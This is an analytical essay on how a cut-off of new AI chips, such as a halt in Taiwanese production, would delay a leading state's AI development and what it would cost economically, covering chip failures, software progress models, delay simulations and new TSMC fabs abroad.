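Power supplies, fans, pumps and cables can come from many factories around the world, but AI chips have to pass through TSMC's fabs and packaging plants. Most of their memory comes from South Korea, but that doesn't help much with repairs, because an operator can't swap a bad memory stack in a finished package and has to replace the whole chip. Network chips and many of the ordinary processors that run AI servers also come from TSMC, so a data centre could run short of them too.

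The best source of spares would be the chips waiting to be switched on, which numbered 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the 12 to 16 million then running failed at 9 per cent a year, owners would need 1.1 to 1.4 million replacements annually, and the waiting chips would cover those losses for about three to seven years. The spares might not fit the same racks as the chips they replaced, but they could do the same work. Owners could also strip dead servers for parts.

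Chips may last longer if owners run them less, as Tom's Hardware suggests. But a chip that runs half the time and lasts twice as long does the same total work, only later, which is a disadvantage for a country in a race. Better cooling looks more promising because it doesn't reduce computing time. In the Titan supercomputer, the GPUs nearest the cold air survived much longer.

### Holding a position and growing

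For a leader that needs to grow, how long chips last makes little difference. If its computing power normally grows 2.6-fold a year, a one-year cut-off leaves it with 38 per cent of the computing power it expected if no chips fail, and 35 per cent if 9 per cent fail each year. After three years, the figures are 6 and 4 per cent. Nearly all the shortfall comes from lost growth.

A leader that only wants to keep what it has is in a far better position. Suppose it can maintain its essential military and civilian AI services on three-quarters of its present computing power. Without spares, it could do so for about five and a half years if it lost 5 per cent of its chips a year, three years at 9 per cent and less than two at 15 per cent. Spares and better software would lengthen these periods. Software that got 10 per cent more useful work from each chip every year would offset annual losses of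 9 per cent.

Holding a lead over a rival is harder, because the rival may keep growing. Chip failures would have little effect on when the rival caught up, though. If China relied on fast-growing output from Huawei and both sides lost 9 per cent of their chips a year, China would catch up only about three months sooner than if no chips failed.

Keeping the world's installed base at its current size would also take few new chips. Replacing 9 per cent a year of the roughly 42 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by September 2026 would take 3.8 million, about a seventh of what buyers received in the preceding year. If fabs outside Taiwan could supply that many each year, they could maintain the installed base indefinitely.

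## How much delay a cut-off would cause

A leader with 38 per cent of the chips it expected can shorten the delay by moving some of them from other work into AI development and by improving its software so that the same result takes less computing. Reassigning chips helps only once, so the delay from a long cut-off depends mostly on whether software keeps improving without new chips. Researchers disagree about that, which is the main reason estimates of the delay range from months to years.

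### Reassigning chips

Much of the world's AI computing power does something other than develop the most advanced models. Epoch AI has estimated how much the five best-equipped developers used in December 2025, counting research, training and service to customers:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
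| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or between 38 and 51 per cent of the 12 to 16 million running worldwide. Epoch AI thinks the five's share was probably under half. The estimates leave out chips that a cloud company uses to run a developer's models for its own customers, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says leaving them out may affect the figures by 10 to 25 per cent.

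The remaining chips do many kinds of work. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and gives about half of its machine-learning capacity to its cloud business. In mid-2025 Meta divided its chips roughly evenly between advanced AI and the systems that pick posts and advertisements for its users. Smaller developers and companies that work on image generation, biology or robotics also use many chips.

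If the United States had lost its supply of new chips at the end of 2025, it could have responded by giving OpenAI nine-tenths of the AI chips running in the country. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide and 72 per cent of them were in the United States, the country had about 11.5 million. OpenAI would have gone from 1.74 million to about 10.4 million, a sixfold increase. Its computing power had been growing fourfold a year, so the transfer would have replaced about 15 months of growth. In 2025 OpenAI used only about half of its computing power for research and training, and the rest for serving customers. If it had used every chip for research and training, its computing power for that work would have risen twelvefold, the equivalent of 21 months of growth.

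This reserve shrinks as the top developers take a larger share of the world's chips. If OpenAI quadruples its computing power again in 2026, as its spending plans suggest, it will end the year with about 7 million of the roughly 42 million H100-equivalents in operation. The same transfer would then raise its total about fourfold, equal to one year of growth instead of 15 months. In a longer example from Epoch AI, the two largest developers start with a fifth of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their share would reach two-fifths after two and a half years and about four-fifths within five. By then the only large reserve left would be the chips that serve the developers' own customers.

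A transfer on this scale would be difficult. The government would have to take chips from companies that compete with the recipient, and the chips are in many places. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips also need different software, although Anthropic already uses all three. But companies can get access to chips quickly if they pay enough. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year, which was more than it had spent on computing in 2025.

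### Getting more out of the same chips

Better software has the same effect as more chips. Researchers account for both with effective compute, which is the computing used in a training run multiplied by a factor for software efficiency. If a new training method reaches the same quality with half the computing, the same amount of computing now provides twice the effective compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that software efficiency has recently grown about 3.5-fold a year.

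The leader in the earlier example has 30 million H100-equivalents and a goal that needs 270 million. If software improves 3.5-fold a year, the goal needs 77 million after one year. After 21 months it needs 30 million, which the leader already has. If its chips had also kept tripling every year, the leader would have reached the goal in 11 months, so the cut-off delays it by about 10 months. Without any software progress, a two-year cut-off delayed the same leader by two years.

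The example assumes that software improves as fast during a cut-off as before it. Until now, software has improved while developers' stocks of chips were growing several-fold a year. Developers use many of those chips to find the improvements, because they have to test new ideas on real models. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research and development computing power for research and experiments rather than for the final training of its products.

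### Whether software needs more chips to improve

Whitfill and colleagues take the view that it does. They start from a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the software and E is the computing power spent on experiments. The exponent λ is below one if parallel experiments partly duplicate each other, and a larger β means that new ideas become harder to find as software improves. In this model, software efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times the rate of experiment computing. One estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95, so the two grow at nearly the same rate. If the growth rate of computing power halves, so do the rates of software progress and overall AI progress.

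Whitfill and colleagues measure AI progress by the time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. It is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. They project it using OpenAI's forecast of its spending on computing, in which growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks in half of its attempts in 2029, but with the slowdown it would do so in 2033. For success in 80 per cent of attempts, the delay is seven years. The trend has sped up since 2024, so the delays are more informative than the dates. They result from slower growth in spending, and a cut-off would be much more severe.

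To test their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the software is the same and only the training computing differs. The time horizon rose with computing in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales. They do not consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top. The test shows that more training computing gives a better model, which few people dispute, but it does not check the assumption that matters most for a cut-off, that software progress depends on experiments. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster on a fixed number of chips. When they add human researchers to the equation, halving the growth of computing power still cuts progress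 by about 45 per cent.

The same equation can describe a complete stop in the supply of new chips. With a constant number of chips for experiments, software keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. If β is 1, a 3.5-fold software improvement that used to take one year takes two. The table applies this to the same leader, assuming the cut-off lasts until the leader reaches the goal.

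| Software progress during the cut-off | Time to the goal | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at 3.5-fold a year | 21 months | 10 months |
| Slows, with λ and β both about 0.5 | 3.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Slows, with λ and β both about 1 | 6.4 years | 5.5 years |

Both slow cases fit the estimated ratio of λ to β equally well, so the ratio alone leaves the delay uncertain by a factor of more than two. The leader can also combine its two remedies. If it doubled the chips available for experiments by taking them from customers, the longest time in the table would fall from 6.4 to 3.3 years.

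*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds experimental evidence that past software gains came largely from growth in computing. By its estimate, most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer and from finding a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes bring larger gains in larger training runs, so developers might have gained much less from them had training runs stayed small. This dependence on larger runs matters less for a leader whose total stock of chips is frozen, because no single run uses more than a small part of a country's chips, so the largest runs could keep growing for some time.

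The opposing view is that AI systems will do the research themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how this could work without new chips. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and more capable models take over tasks that only humans could do. Both speed up research, which improves the software again. The paper leaves experiments out of its model, though it notes that a shortage of chips for them could hold back progress.

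Whether AI researchers could make up for missing experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) made the first empirical estimates of it for AI research, and its two versions gave opposite results. In the baseline version, computing and research labour replace each other easily, so AI could speed up its own development on a limited stock of chips. The other version accounts for the growing amount of computing needed for experiments at the scale of the latest models. It puts the elasticity close to zero, which means extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. The paper's data on wages and research computing are too limited to settle which version is right. In practice, the two versions differ on whether researchers can learn what they need from small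 experiments or have to repeat them at full scale.

Even if AI labour can replace experiments, it also needs chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists chips for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers as separate possible bottlenecks, along with a shortage of human labour. A cut-off would stop the growth of all three uses of chips.

If the most optimistic estimates of software progress are right, a year without the usual 2.6-fold growth in chips would hardly be noticeable. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that effective compute would grow about a million-fold in the first year after AI takes over all research at an AI company, if the company goes as fast as it can. But this estimate applies only once AI has fully automated the research. Until then, the evidence suggests that software progress at a leading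 company would slow considerably without new chips, though by how much is unclear.

### A simulation of lost chips and lost production

A simulation released in 2026 gives the most detailed published estimate of the delay. It calculates how much later the United States or China would reach advanced AI after losing installed chips, chip production or both.

The simulation sets a target in effective compute and calculates when each country could train a model of that size. The targets correspond to two milestones in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model by AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The earlier milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which can automate all research on AI software and makes human researchers obsolete. The later one is superintelligence, which AI Futures Project defines as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their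 lead over the typical professional at virtually all mental tasks.

The chip forecast comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*. Dean expected the world's stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. The simulation divides this stock between countries using Epoch AI's data, and lowers China's share from about 14 per cent to 9 per cent, assuming that the United States will partly close China's foreign sources of chips.

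The simulation models software progress with the AI Futures Project's equations, in which progress depends jointly on coding, chips for experiments and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. More chips speed up progress, but with diminishing returns. As AI takes over coding, further gains in coding matter less and less, because the project runs short of chips for experiments.

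The simulation then varies four things: the share of a country's installed chips that it loses, whether chip production stops as well, whether the losses happen once or continue, and whether the government gives the surviving chips to a single project. The delay is how much later the target is reached than it would have been without any loss.

Losing installed chips alone causes little delay, even if a country loses between half and 90 per cent of them. Chips are arriving so fast that new deliveries soon outnumber the lost ones. Simple arithmetic with Dean's growth rate shows the difference between losing the old chips and losing the new ones:

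| Computing power, as a share of what the country would have had | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of installed chips lost, deliveries continue | 60% | 82% | 92% |
| Installed chips intact, deliveries stop | 44% | 20% | 9% |

In the simulation, losing chip production, which removes more than 90 per cent of new computing power for several years, causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long as losing only installed chips. A country that loses production falls further behind every year instead of catching up, as it does when it loses only installed chips.

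The delay from a stop in chip production peaks early, while AI development is still immature. It levels off at a low value at about the time the first clear evidence of very powerful models appears, because by then the leader has already installed most of the chips it needs. Losing installed chips as well as production hardly raises the peak, but the delay stays high for longer, because a country with few chips left depends more on new ones. Continuing losses cause the longest delays, because with diminishing returns each further chip a project loses matters more than the one before.

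No scenario produced a delay of more than three years when the loss came in the last year before superintelligence. Across all the scenarios, the simulation's author suggests assuming a delay of roughly one to five years, and concludes that a state determined to keep going would eventually succeed.

A much simpler model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper on how long an agreed pause in AI development could last, gives the same pattern. It covers the period between the full automation of AI coding and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Gan assumes that quadrupling the chips used for research only doubles its speed, and that better models make research up to ten times as fast by the end of the period. With computing power doubling every six months, the period lasts 18 months. If the supply of chips stops for good at the start and nothing else changes, Gan's equations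 give 32 months, a delay of about 14 months. If it stops six months in, the delay is about five months, and if it stops after a year, just over one month. The scenario is illustrative, and Gan took several of the inputs from AI Futures Project, so these figures do not independently confirm the simulation. Late losses matter so little because progress speeds up so much towards the end that the leader needs only a few more months of research, and the chips it already has are nearly enough for those months.

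### Concentrating the remaining chips

In the simulation, reassigning chips nearly cancels the delay from a large one-off loss of installed chips combined with a loss of production. The government gives nine-tenths of the surviving chips, and of all later deliveries, to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses everything for AI development. Customers initially used 37 per cent of that company's computing power.

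If the country loses only its chip production, the leading company can end up with more computing power than it would have had without the loss. The author's example is a blockade of Taiwan that frightens the American government into concentrating its chips, and so speeds up the project it was meant to slow down. Gan's model again gives a similar result. In it, a company at full speed uses half of its computing power for research on more capable models and 5 per cent for safety research. If it also moved the remaining 45 per cent from customers to capability research when the supply stopped, the 14-month delay would shrink to about five months. With eight times as much computing power for research, which is about what the transfer to OpenAI would yield at the end of 2026, the period would last 11 months instead of 18.

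These comparisons understate the harm of a cut-off, because a government could also concentrate its chips without losing any, and would then go even faster. If the leader would have done this anyway, the cut-off causes the full delay. The loss speeds up the leading company only if fear of losing the race leads the government to take a step it would otherwise have refused. That is plausible, since taking computing power from Google's cloud customers would be hard to justify in normal times. But this is an argument about politics, and the size of the effect depends on how likely the government was to act without a crisis.

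### Assumptions that change the result

The simulation assumes that the government keeps racing whatever the consequences. This assumption matters more than any of the numbers for a threat against chip factories, because the threat is meant to make the leader choose something other than racing. The threatening state could impose a delay of one to five years on a leader that refuses to bargain. A leader that hesitated, or decided the remaining risks were not worth taking, would lose more time.

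Money could run short as well. The simulation predicts that private investors and insurers would pull back from AI infrastructure after such losses, and it assumes that the government would pay to keep construction on its original schedule. That would be a heavy burden, with world spending near $1 trillion a year. Concentrating the chips would add to it, because a company that stopped serving customers would lose revenue just when it needed to pay for new chips at crisis prices. This revenue can be large. Anthropic's sales rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

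The simulation also moves chips to the leading company in the same month as the loss. If the government needed a year to gain legal control of the chips and adapt the software to them, the company would have only its existing chips during that year. Less money and a slower transfer would both lengthen the delay.

Other assumptions exaggerate the delay. The simulation removes more than 90 per cent of new computing power for years, so any fab that kept running elsewhere or reopened sooner would shorten the delay. The four to eight months of chips already in the pipeline when production stops would also shorten it, especially in a short cut-off.

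Dean's chip forecast, written in April 2025, is out of date. The stock is on course to pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, not 40 million, and has been growing 2.6-fold a year instead of 2.25-fold. At that rate it will reach 100 million three months earlier than Dean predicted. A cut-off would therefore take away more computing power than the simulation assumes, leaving 38 per cent of the expected amount after a year instead of 44 per cent. But the leader would also reach any given stock of chips sooner, so the period when a cut-off does the most harm would end earlier.

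The uncertainty about software matters most. In AI Futures Project's model, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence can take a few months, or much longer if progress stalls until more chips arrive. A cut-off would barely change the date of superintelligence in the fast cases but would determine it in the slow ones. With the median settings, research taste alone doesn't produce an explosion, because each doubling of research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. In 38 per cent of the runs, the doublings get faster. One of the forecasters wrote that he trusted the model less on the step to superintelligence than on the earlier ones.

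The model also leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, and research directions that need few chips, which a project short of chips would presumably prefer. Including either would shorten the delay. However, a later revision added the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better software. That slowed the last stage somewhat, which leaves more time for missing chips to have an effect.

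The forecast dates have moved repeatedly. The 2025 version put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months after that, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Shifts of a year or more are as long as many of the delays the simulation calculates. If powerful AI is closer than the model assumed, the same cut-off would cause less delay, because fewer of the missing chips would have arrived in time to matter.

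## The economic cost of losing new chips

As a leader gets closer to its goal, a cut-off of new chips delays it less but may cost it more money. If AI keeps becoming more useful, each new chip earns more, so the same interruption does more economic harm every year. This is the best argument against a steady decline in leverage.

Threats against chip factories carry economic leverage because losing new chips would mean lost output, cancelled investment and falling share prices. The size of that loss depends on how many chips fail to arrive and what each would have earned. The threats also carry strategic leverage because losing the chips would delay the leading state in gaining an advantage over other states. The length of the delay depends on how much computing power the leader still needs.

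The delay and the economic loss from a cut-off can move in opposite directions. The leader in the earlier example has 30 million H100-equivalents, triples them every year and needs 270 million. A one-year cut-off that starts now delays it by a year and deprives it of 60 million H100-equivalents. One that starts two years from now causes no delay but deprives it of 540 million. If the earnings of one H100-equivalent fall 1.3-fold a year, as fast as chips become more cost-effective, the computing power lost in the later cut-off would still be worth more than five times as much as that lost in the earlier one. The example overstates how much the economic loss grows, because the leader would have to more than double its spending on chips every year, which it could not do for long.

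### Why inputs to AI may gain value

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who writes about AI and middle powers, gives a general reason to expect chips to become more valuable. When intelligence becomes cheap, he argues, whatever is still scarce limits what people can do with it and so rises in value. His examples include robotics, industrial data, factories and the chip supply chain, where the Netherlands and Taiwan are the obvious cases. He wants middle powers to trade such assets for access to AI and for military protection. The same reasoning applies to threats, since losing a more valuable input does more damage.

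The 2026 chip market supports his view so far. The installed base grew 2.6-fold in a year, yet the rent on four-year-old H100s went up, so demand must have grown faster than supply. If supply catches up, the leader will put additional chips to less and less valuable uses, and losing them will matter less.

In Leicht's account, the owner of a bottleneck can also lose bargaining power as the bottleneck becomes more valuable, because the United States then has more reason to produce the input at home and cut the middle powers out. Washington has already pressed TSMC to build factories in Arizona. Leicht advises middle powers to negotiate early because the terms will get worse as AI gets bigger.

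### What the AI boom is worth

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year. That is nearly three times what they spent two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027. Most of the growth in this spending goes into AI, though some of the total goes to other things.

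Nvidia earned a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Its customers paid about four dollars for every dollar the products cost the company, a sign of strong demand. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). About 93 per cent of its revenue comes from data centres. A long cut-off of new chips would eliminate most of that income once the chips already in the supply chain ran out.

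The effect on American output is much smaller than these sums suggest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) puts spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about 2.5 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), or $840 billion a year. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which this spending had stayed on its earlier trend. He found that the extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. The effect is small because GDP counts only what a country produces. Statisticians add an imported chip to investment but subtract the same amount as an import, and Furman assumes that about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI investment and AI-related imports had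 about equal and opposite effects on growth in the third quarter.

Economists at the Federal Reserve estimated a larger effect, with AI accounting for about 0.73 percentage points of 2.1 per cent growth in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). But that is an annualised rate for a single quarter, and the estimate includes software and power infrastructure.

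If new chips stopped coming, the United States would therefore lose little production at first. The larger loss would be the computing that the missing chips would have done. Rents give a rough estimate of its value. If the American stock of about 30 million H100-equivalents would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold during a one-year cut-off, it would be 20 million short on average. An H100 earned about $24,000 a year at the October 2026 transaction price, so the loss would be about $490 billion, or 1.4 per cent of GDP. If chips in the pipeline covered the first six months, it would be about $160 billion, or 0.5 per cent. Newer chips probably rent for less per unit of computing, which would reduce these figures. But a shortage would raise rents, and customers gain more from computing than they pay for it, so the loss could also be larger.

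The leader could also lose stock market gains. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since the release of ChatGPT. Shareholders who feel richer spend more, and including this effect raises the boom's contribution to GDP from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent. If both the building boom and the share gains disappeared, growth in his model would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after, which would not be a recession.

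A sudden stop could be worse than the model implies, because companies have borrowed heavily to pay for the boom. Fitzgerald reports that the four big spenders' combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell by 70 per cent in a year to about $62 billion. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects large technology firms to issue more than $305 billion in AI-related bonds in 2026. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, by Vamvakidis and Wu of the International Monetary Fund (2026), examines 14 deals in which AI companies finance one another. The deals exchanged about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

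Companies that had promised lenders revenue from chips they could no longer buy would struggle to repay their loans. The big cloud companies might do better, because they would save the cost of new chips and could charge customers more to use the ones they own. Nvidia and the builders of half-finished data centres would be among the biggest losers.

### What a halt in Taiwan would cost

A halt in all Taiwanese chip production would cost far more than the loss of AI chips alone, because it would also affect phones, cars and machinery. The published estimates of the first-year loss vary widely:

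| Estimate | Event | US GDP | Chinese GDP | World GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2022 | Loss of Taiwan's chips | −11% | −16% | Not reported |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | One-year blockade of Taiwan | −3.2% | −8.9% | −5.3% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | War between the US and China over Taiwan | −6.6% | −11% | −9.6% |

The blockade is the closest match to a cut-off, since most of the damage in that scenario comes from the missing chips. Based on production capacity in 2024, Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated that without Taiwan the world would lose 62 per cent of its most advanced logic chips and 31 per cent of less advanced ones. It assumed that industries would cut output in proportion, because a product that lacks one chip cannot ship. Output of phones and other advanced electronics therefore falls by 60 per cent, and that of cars and home electronics by 30 per cent. Bloomberg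 Economics then traced the effects on suppliers such as metal producers, and added tariffs of 50 per cent between the United States and China and a jump in financial uncertainty. The war scenario goes further, with an end to US–Chinese trade, disrupted ports and a halt to Chinese chip exports, and would cost the world about $10.6 trillion.

The proportional rule could overstate or understate the loss. Stockpiles and substitutes would reduce it, but if every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, a war would cost the world more than 15 per cent of GDP. Bloomberg Economics also expects that a real blockade would last much less than a year.

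McKinsey's figures are harder to judge. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, commissioned them in 2022 and kept the report confidential. Mickle described its contents in 2026 in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. McKinsey estimated losses of $2.5 trillion for the United States and $2.8 trillion for China. Its figure for the United States is much larger than Bloomberg Economics' figure, even though McKinsey expected many large technology companies to have enough chips for several months and Bloomberg Economics expects inventories to run out within weeks. Outsiders cannot check why. The association's members also stood to gain from subsidies for American factories, which became law in 2022.

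We can learn little about AI from these figures, because Bloomberg Economics used trade data from 2022, before the boom began. It also warns that a market crash and a slump in investment could add to the American losses. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* gives its previous estimate, from 2024. Industries that use chips directly produced nearly $6 trillion in both versions, and their share of world output slipped from 5.6 to 5.3 per cent. But the exposure has grown among TSMC's largest customers. The top 20 were worth about $7.4 trillion in the earlier version, and by 2026 the ten largest alone were worth $14 trillion.

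The threat to share prices is therefore the economic leverage that has grown most. The largest American technology companies make up more than 30 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. *With AI Stocks Representing Half The S&P 500* (Scott, 2026) puts the share of all AI-related companies at nearly half. The much larger threat to the production of phones, cars and machinery has hardly changed, and the leader's stock of AI chips does not reduce it.

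### Whether the leader would give in

A large loss gives leverage only if the leader would lose less by giving in. U.S. GDP is about $33.6 trillion, so the percentage loss in the blockade estimate would come to about $1.1 trillion in the first year.

Suppose a threatening state demands that the United States stop developing advanced AI for a year. A government that sees AI as an ordinary industry might value a year of progress at what the country spends on it, about $840 billion. That government would be better off accepting the demand, provided it believed that no others would follow.

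A government that believes it is close to a decisive advantage would reject any demand that lowered its chance of success by more than about three percentage points, even if it valued that advantage at only one year of GDP. With a rival close behind, a year's pause would probably reduce its chance by more than that. If the government saw the advantage as a matter of national survival, no plausible economic loss would make it comply.

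The rising value of AI therefore does not help a state that wants the leader to slow down or share its AI, because it increases both what the leader would lose if the threat were carried out and what it would give up by conceding. Economic leverage should last longer when a state demands only a small concession, such as a tariff cut or a promise not to use AI to disarm the threatening state.

Governments have accepted heavy economic losses for strategic aims before. Mickle reports that in 2021 chip executives doubted China would seize Taiwan, because doing so would damage its own economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told them the invasion showed that countries would take territory even if it hurt their economies. Russia is only one case, though, and its government answers less to voters and investors than an American one does. Losing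 chips would hurt companies within weeks or months, while the benefits of an AI lead would still be uncertain. In January 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that losing Taiwan's chip capacity would be "an economic apocalypse". Such fear might make a government give in, but so far it has mainly led the US government to push for factories at home.

Leicht doubts that an AI race will end with one system that settles everything. He expects AI to make existing armies and industries more effective. If he is right, the leader can never ignore its economy, because lost industrial output also weakens its strategic position. Economic losses would then still have some strategic effect even late in the race.

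### Losses on both sides

The threatening state would share the economic loss, and might lose more than the leader. In the blockade estimate, China loses 8.9 per cent of GDP, nearly three times the American share. Part of China's loss comes from American tariffs, but it would have to expect such retaliation. In the war estimate, the United States loses 6.6 per cent, while India and the United Kingdom, both nuclear-armed states far from Taiwan, lose 8 per cent and 6.1 per cent. A cut-off without a war would cost all three countries less. On these figures, Dylan's condition that the leading power must lose more than the state that threatens it fails for China and India, and holds only narrowly for the United Kingdom.

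A war would also damage other economies, costing South Korea 23 per cent of its GDP, Japan 14.7 per cent and the European Union 10.9 per cent. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) warns that building other sources of chips will take decades and that Europe lacks the money and political will. These countries might press Washington to give in, which would add to the threat's leverage, or they might join it in punishing the state that made the threat, including any ally that had depended on their trade.

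Strategic harm is less evenly shared than economic harm, because a country outside the AI race has no lead to lose. A threatening state would therefore prefer to delay the leader's AI without harming other economies. A general halt to Taiwan's chip production would also harm other economies, because the island's factories supply phone and car makers, including those in the threatening state.

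## New chip factories in the United States, Japan and Germany

A halt in Taiwan would do far less harm if factories elsewhere could keep making the same chips. TSMC now has one fab running in Arizona and one in Japan, is building another in Germany, and has promised many more. The third premise is that these plants make Taiwan's easier to replace. Whether they do depends on which chips each fab can make and whether those chips still have to pass through Taiwan before anyone can use them.

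Chipmakers name their processes 4 nm, 3 nm, 2 nm and so on. The numbers no longer measure any part of the chip, but a smaller number means a newer generation, which fits more transistors in the same area and uses less power. TSMC calls the successors to its 2 nm process A16 and A14. Phones usually get a new process first, and AI chips follow a year or more later. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4 nm process and its new Vera Rubin chips use a 3 nm one, so a fab whose most advanced process is 12 nm cannot make a competitive AI chip.

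### What exists in Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona fab has been making 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the fab now contributes to the company's profits. When TSMC announced the fab in 2020, it planned for 20,000 wafers a month. In 2022 it expected more than 600,000 wafers a year from its first two Arizona fabs, or about 50,000 a month.

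Much of the first fab's output goes into phones and computers. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Apple expects the fab to have made more than 100 million of its chips by the end of 2026, and that AMD has shipped millions of processors from it. The fab can also make AI chips, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona.

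The second fab will be TSMC's first outside Taiwan to make 3 nm chips. TSMC has finished the building and is installing equipment. C.C. Wei, its chairman and chief executive, said in October that volume production would start in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned, according to a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026).

The dates for the later fabs are vaguer. Chen reports that equipment will start to arrive at the third fab in September 2027 and that TSMC was preparing the site of the fourth in July 2026. The second fab needs less than a year from its first equipment to volume production. If the third is as quick, Arizona could be making 2 nm chips by about the middle of 2028, but this is an extrapolation, not a date TSMC has promised. The company broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026, and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on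 its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) notes that TSMC has announced no production date for it.

At the groundbreaking, Wei spoke of an additional $100 billion, and President Trump added it to the $265 billion that TSMC had already promised. Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026) reports that the company then corrected him. The $265 billion already included the $100 billion, which Wei had first announced in July. The White House still gives the total as $365 billion. TSMC says the money will pay for 12 fabs and packaging plants and a research centre.

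It will take a long time to spend. The total is more than four times the $60 to $64 billion that TSMC plans to invest worldwide in 2026. If a third of the company's budget went to Arizona every year, $265 billion would take about 13 years at the 2026 rate. It would take about nine years at $90 billion a year, which is what the bank UBS predicts for 2027. (TSMC has already spent part of the money, so the remaining time is somewhat shorter.)

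TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives no timetable for the latest $100 billion. When two analysts asked for one, Wei answered that the company had a plan but that the pace would depend on the market and customers' demand. A slump in AI would therefore delay the later fabs. It would also slow the growth of the installed base, the other source of protection against a cut-off.

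### Japan, Germany and TSMC's rivals

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, has been in volume production since the end of 2024 and is designed for 55,000 wafers a month at 12 to 28 nm. TSMC is now expanding there to make image sensors for cameras. Its fab in Dresden, Germany, will use the same range of processes to make chips for cars and industrial machinery. In 2023, TSMC planned for the Dresden fab to start production by the end of 2027 and make 40,000 wafers a month.

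The fabs in Japan and Germany cannot make AI processors, so they don't weaken a threat to the supply of AI chips. They do slightly reduce the wider economic damage from a halt in Taiwan, which would also cut car production, because some European carmakers can buy from Dresden. A state that relies on economic harm to America's allies would therefore lose some leverage, but this would not affect a state that wants to delay the leader's AI.

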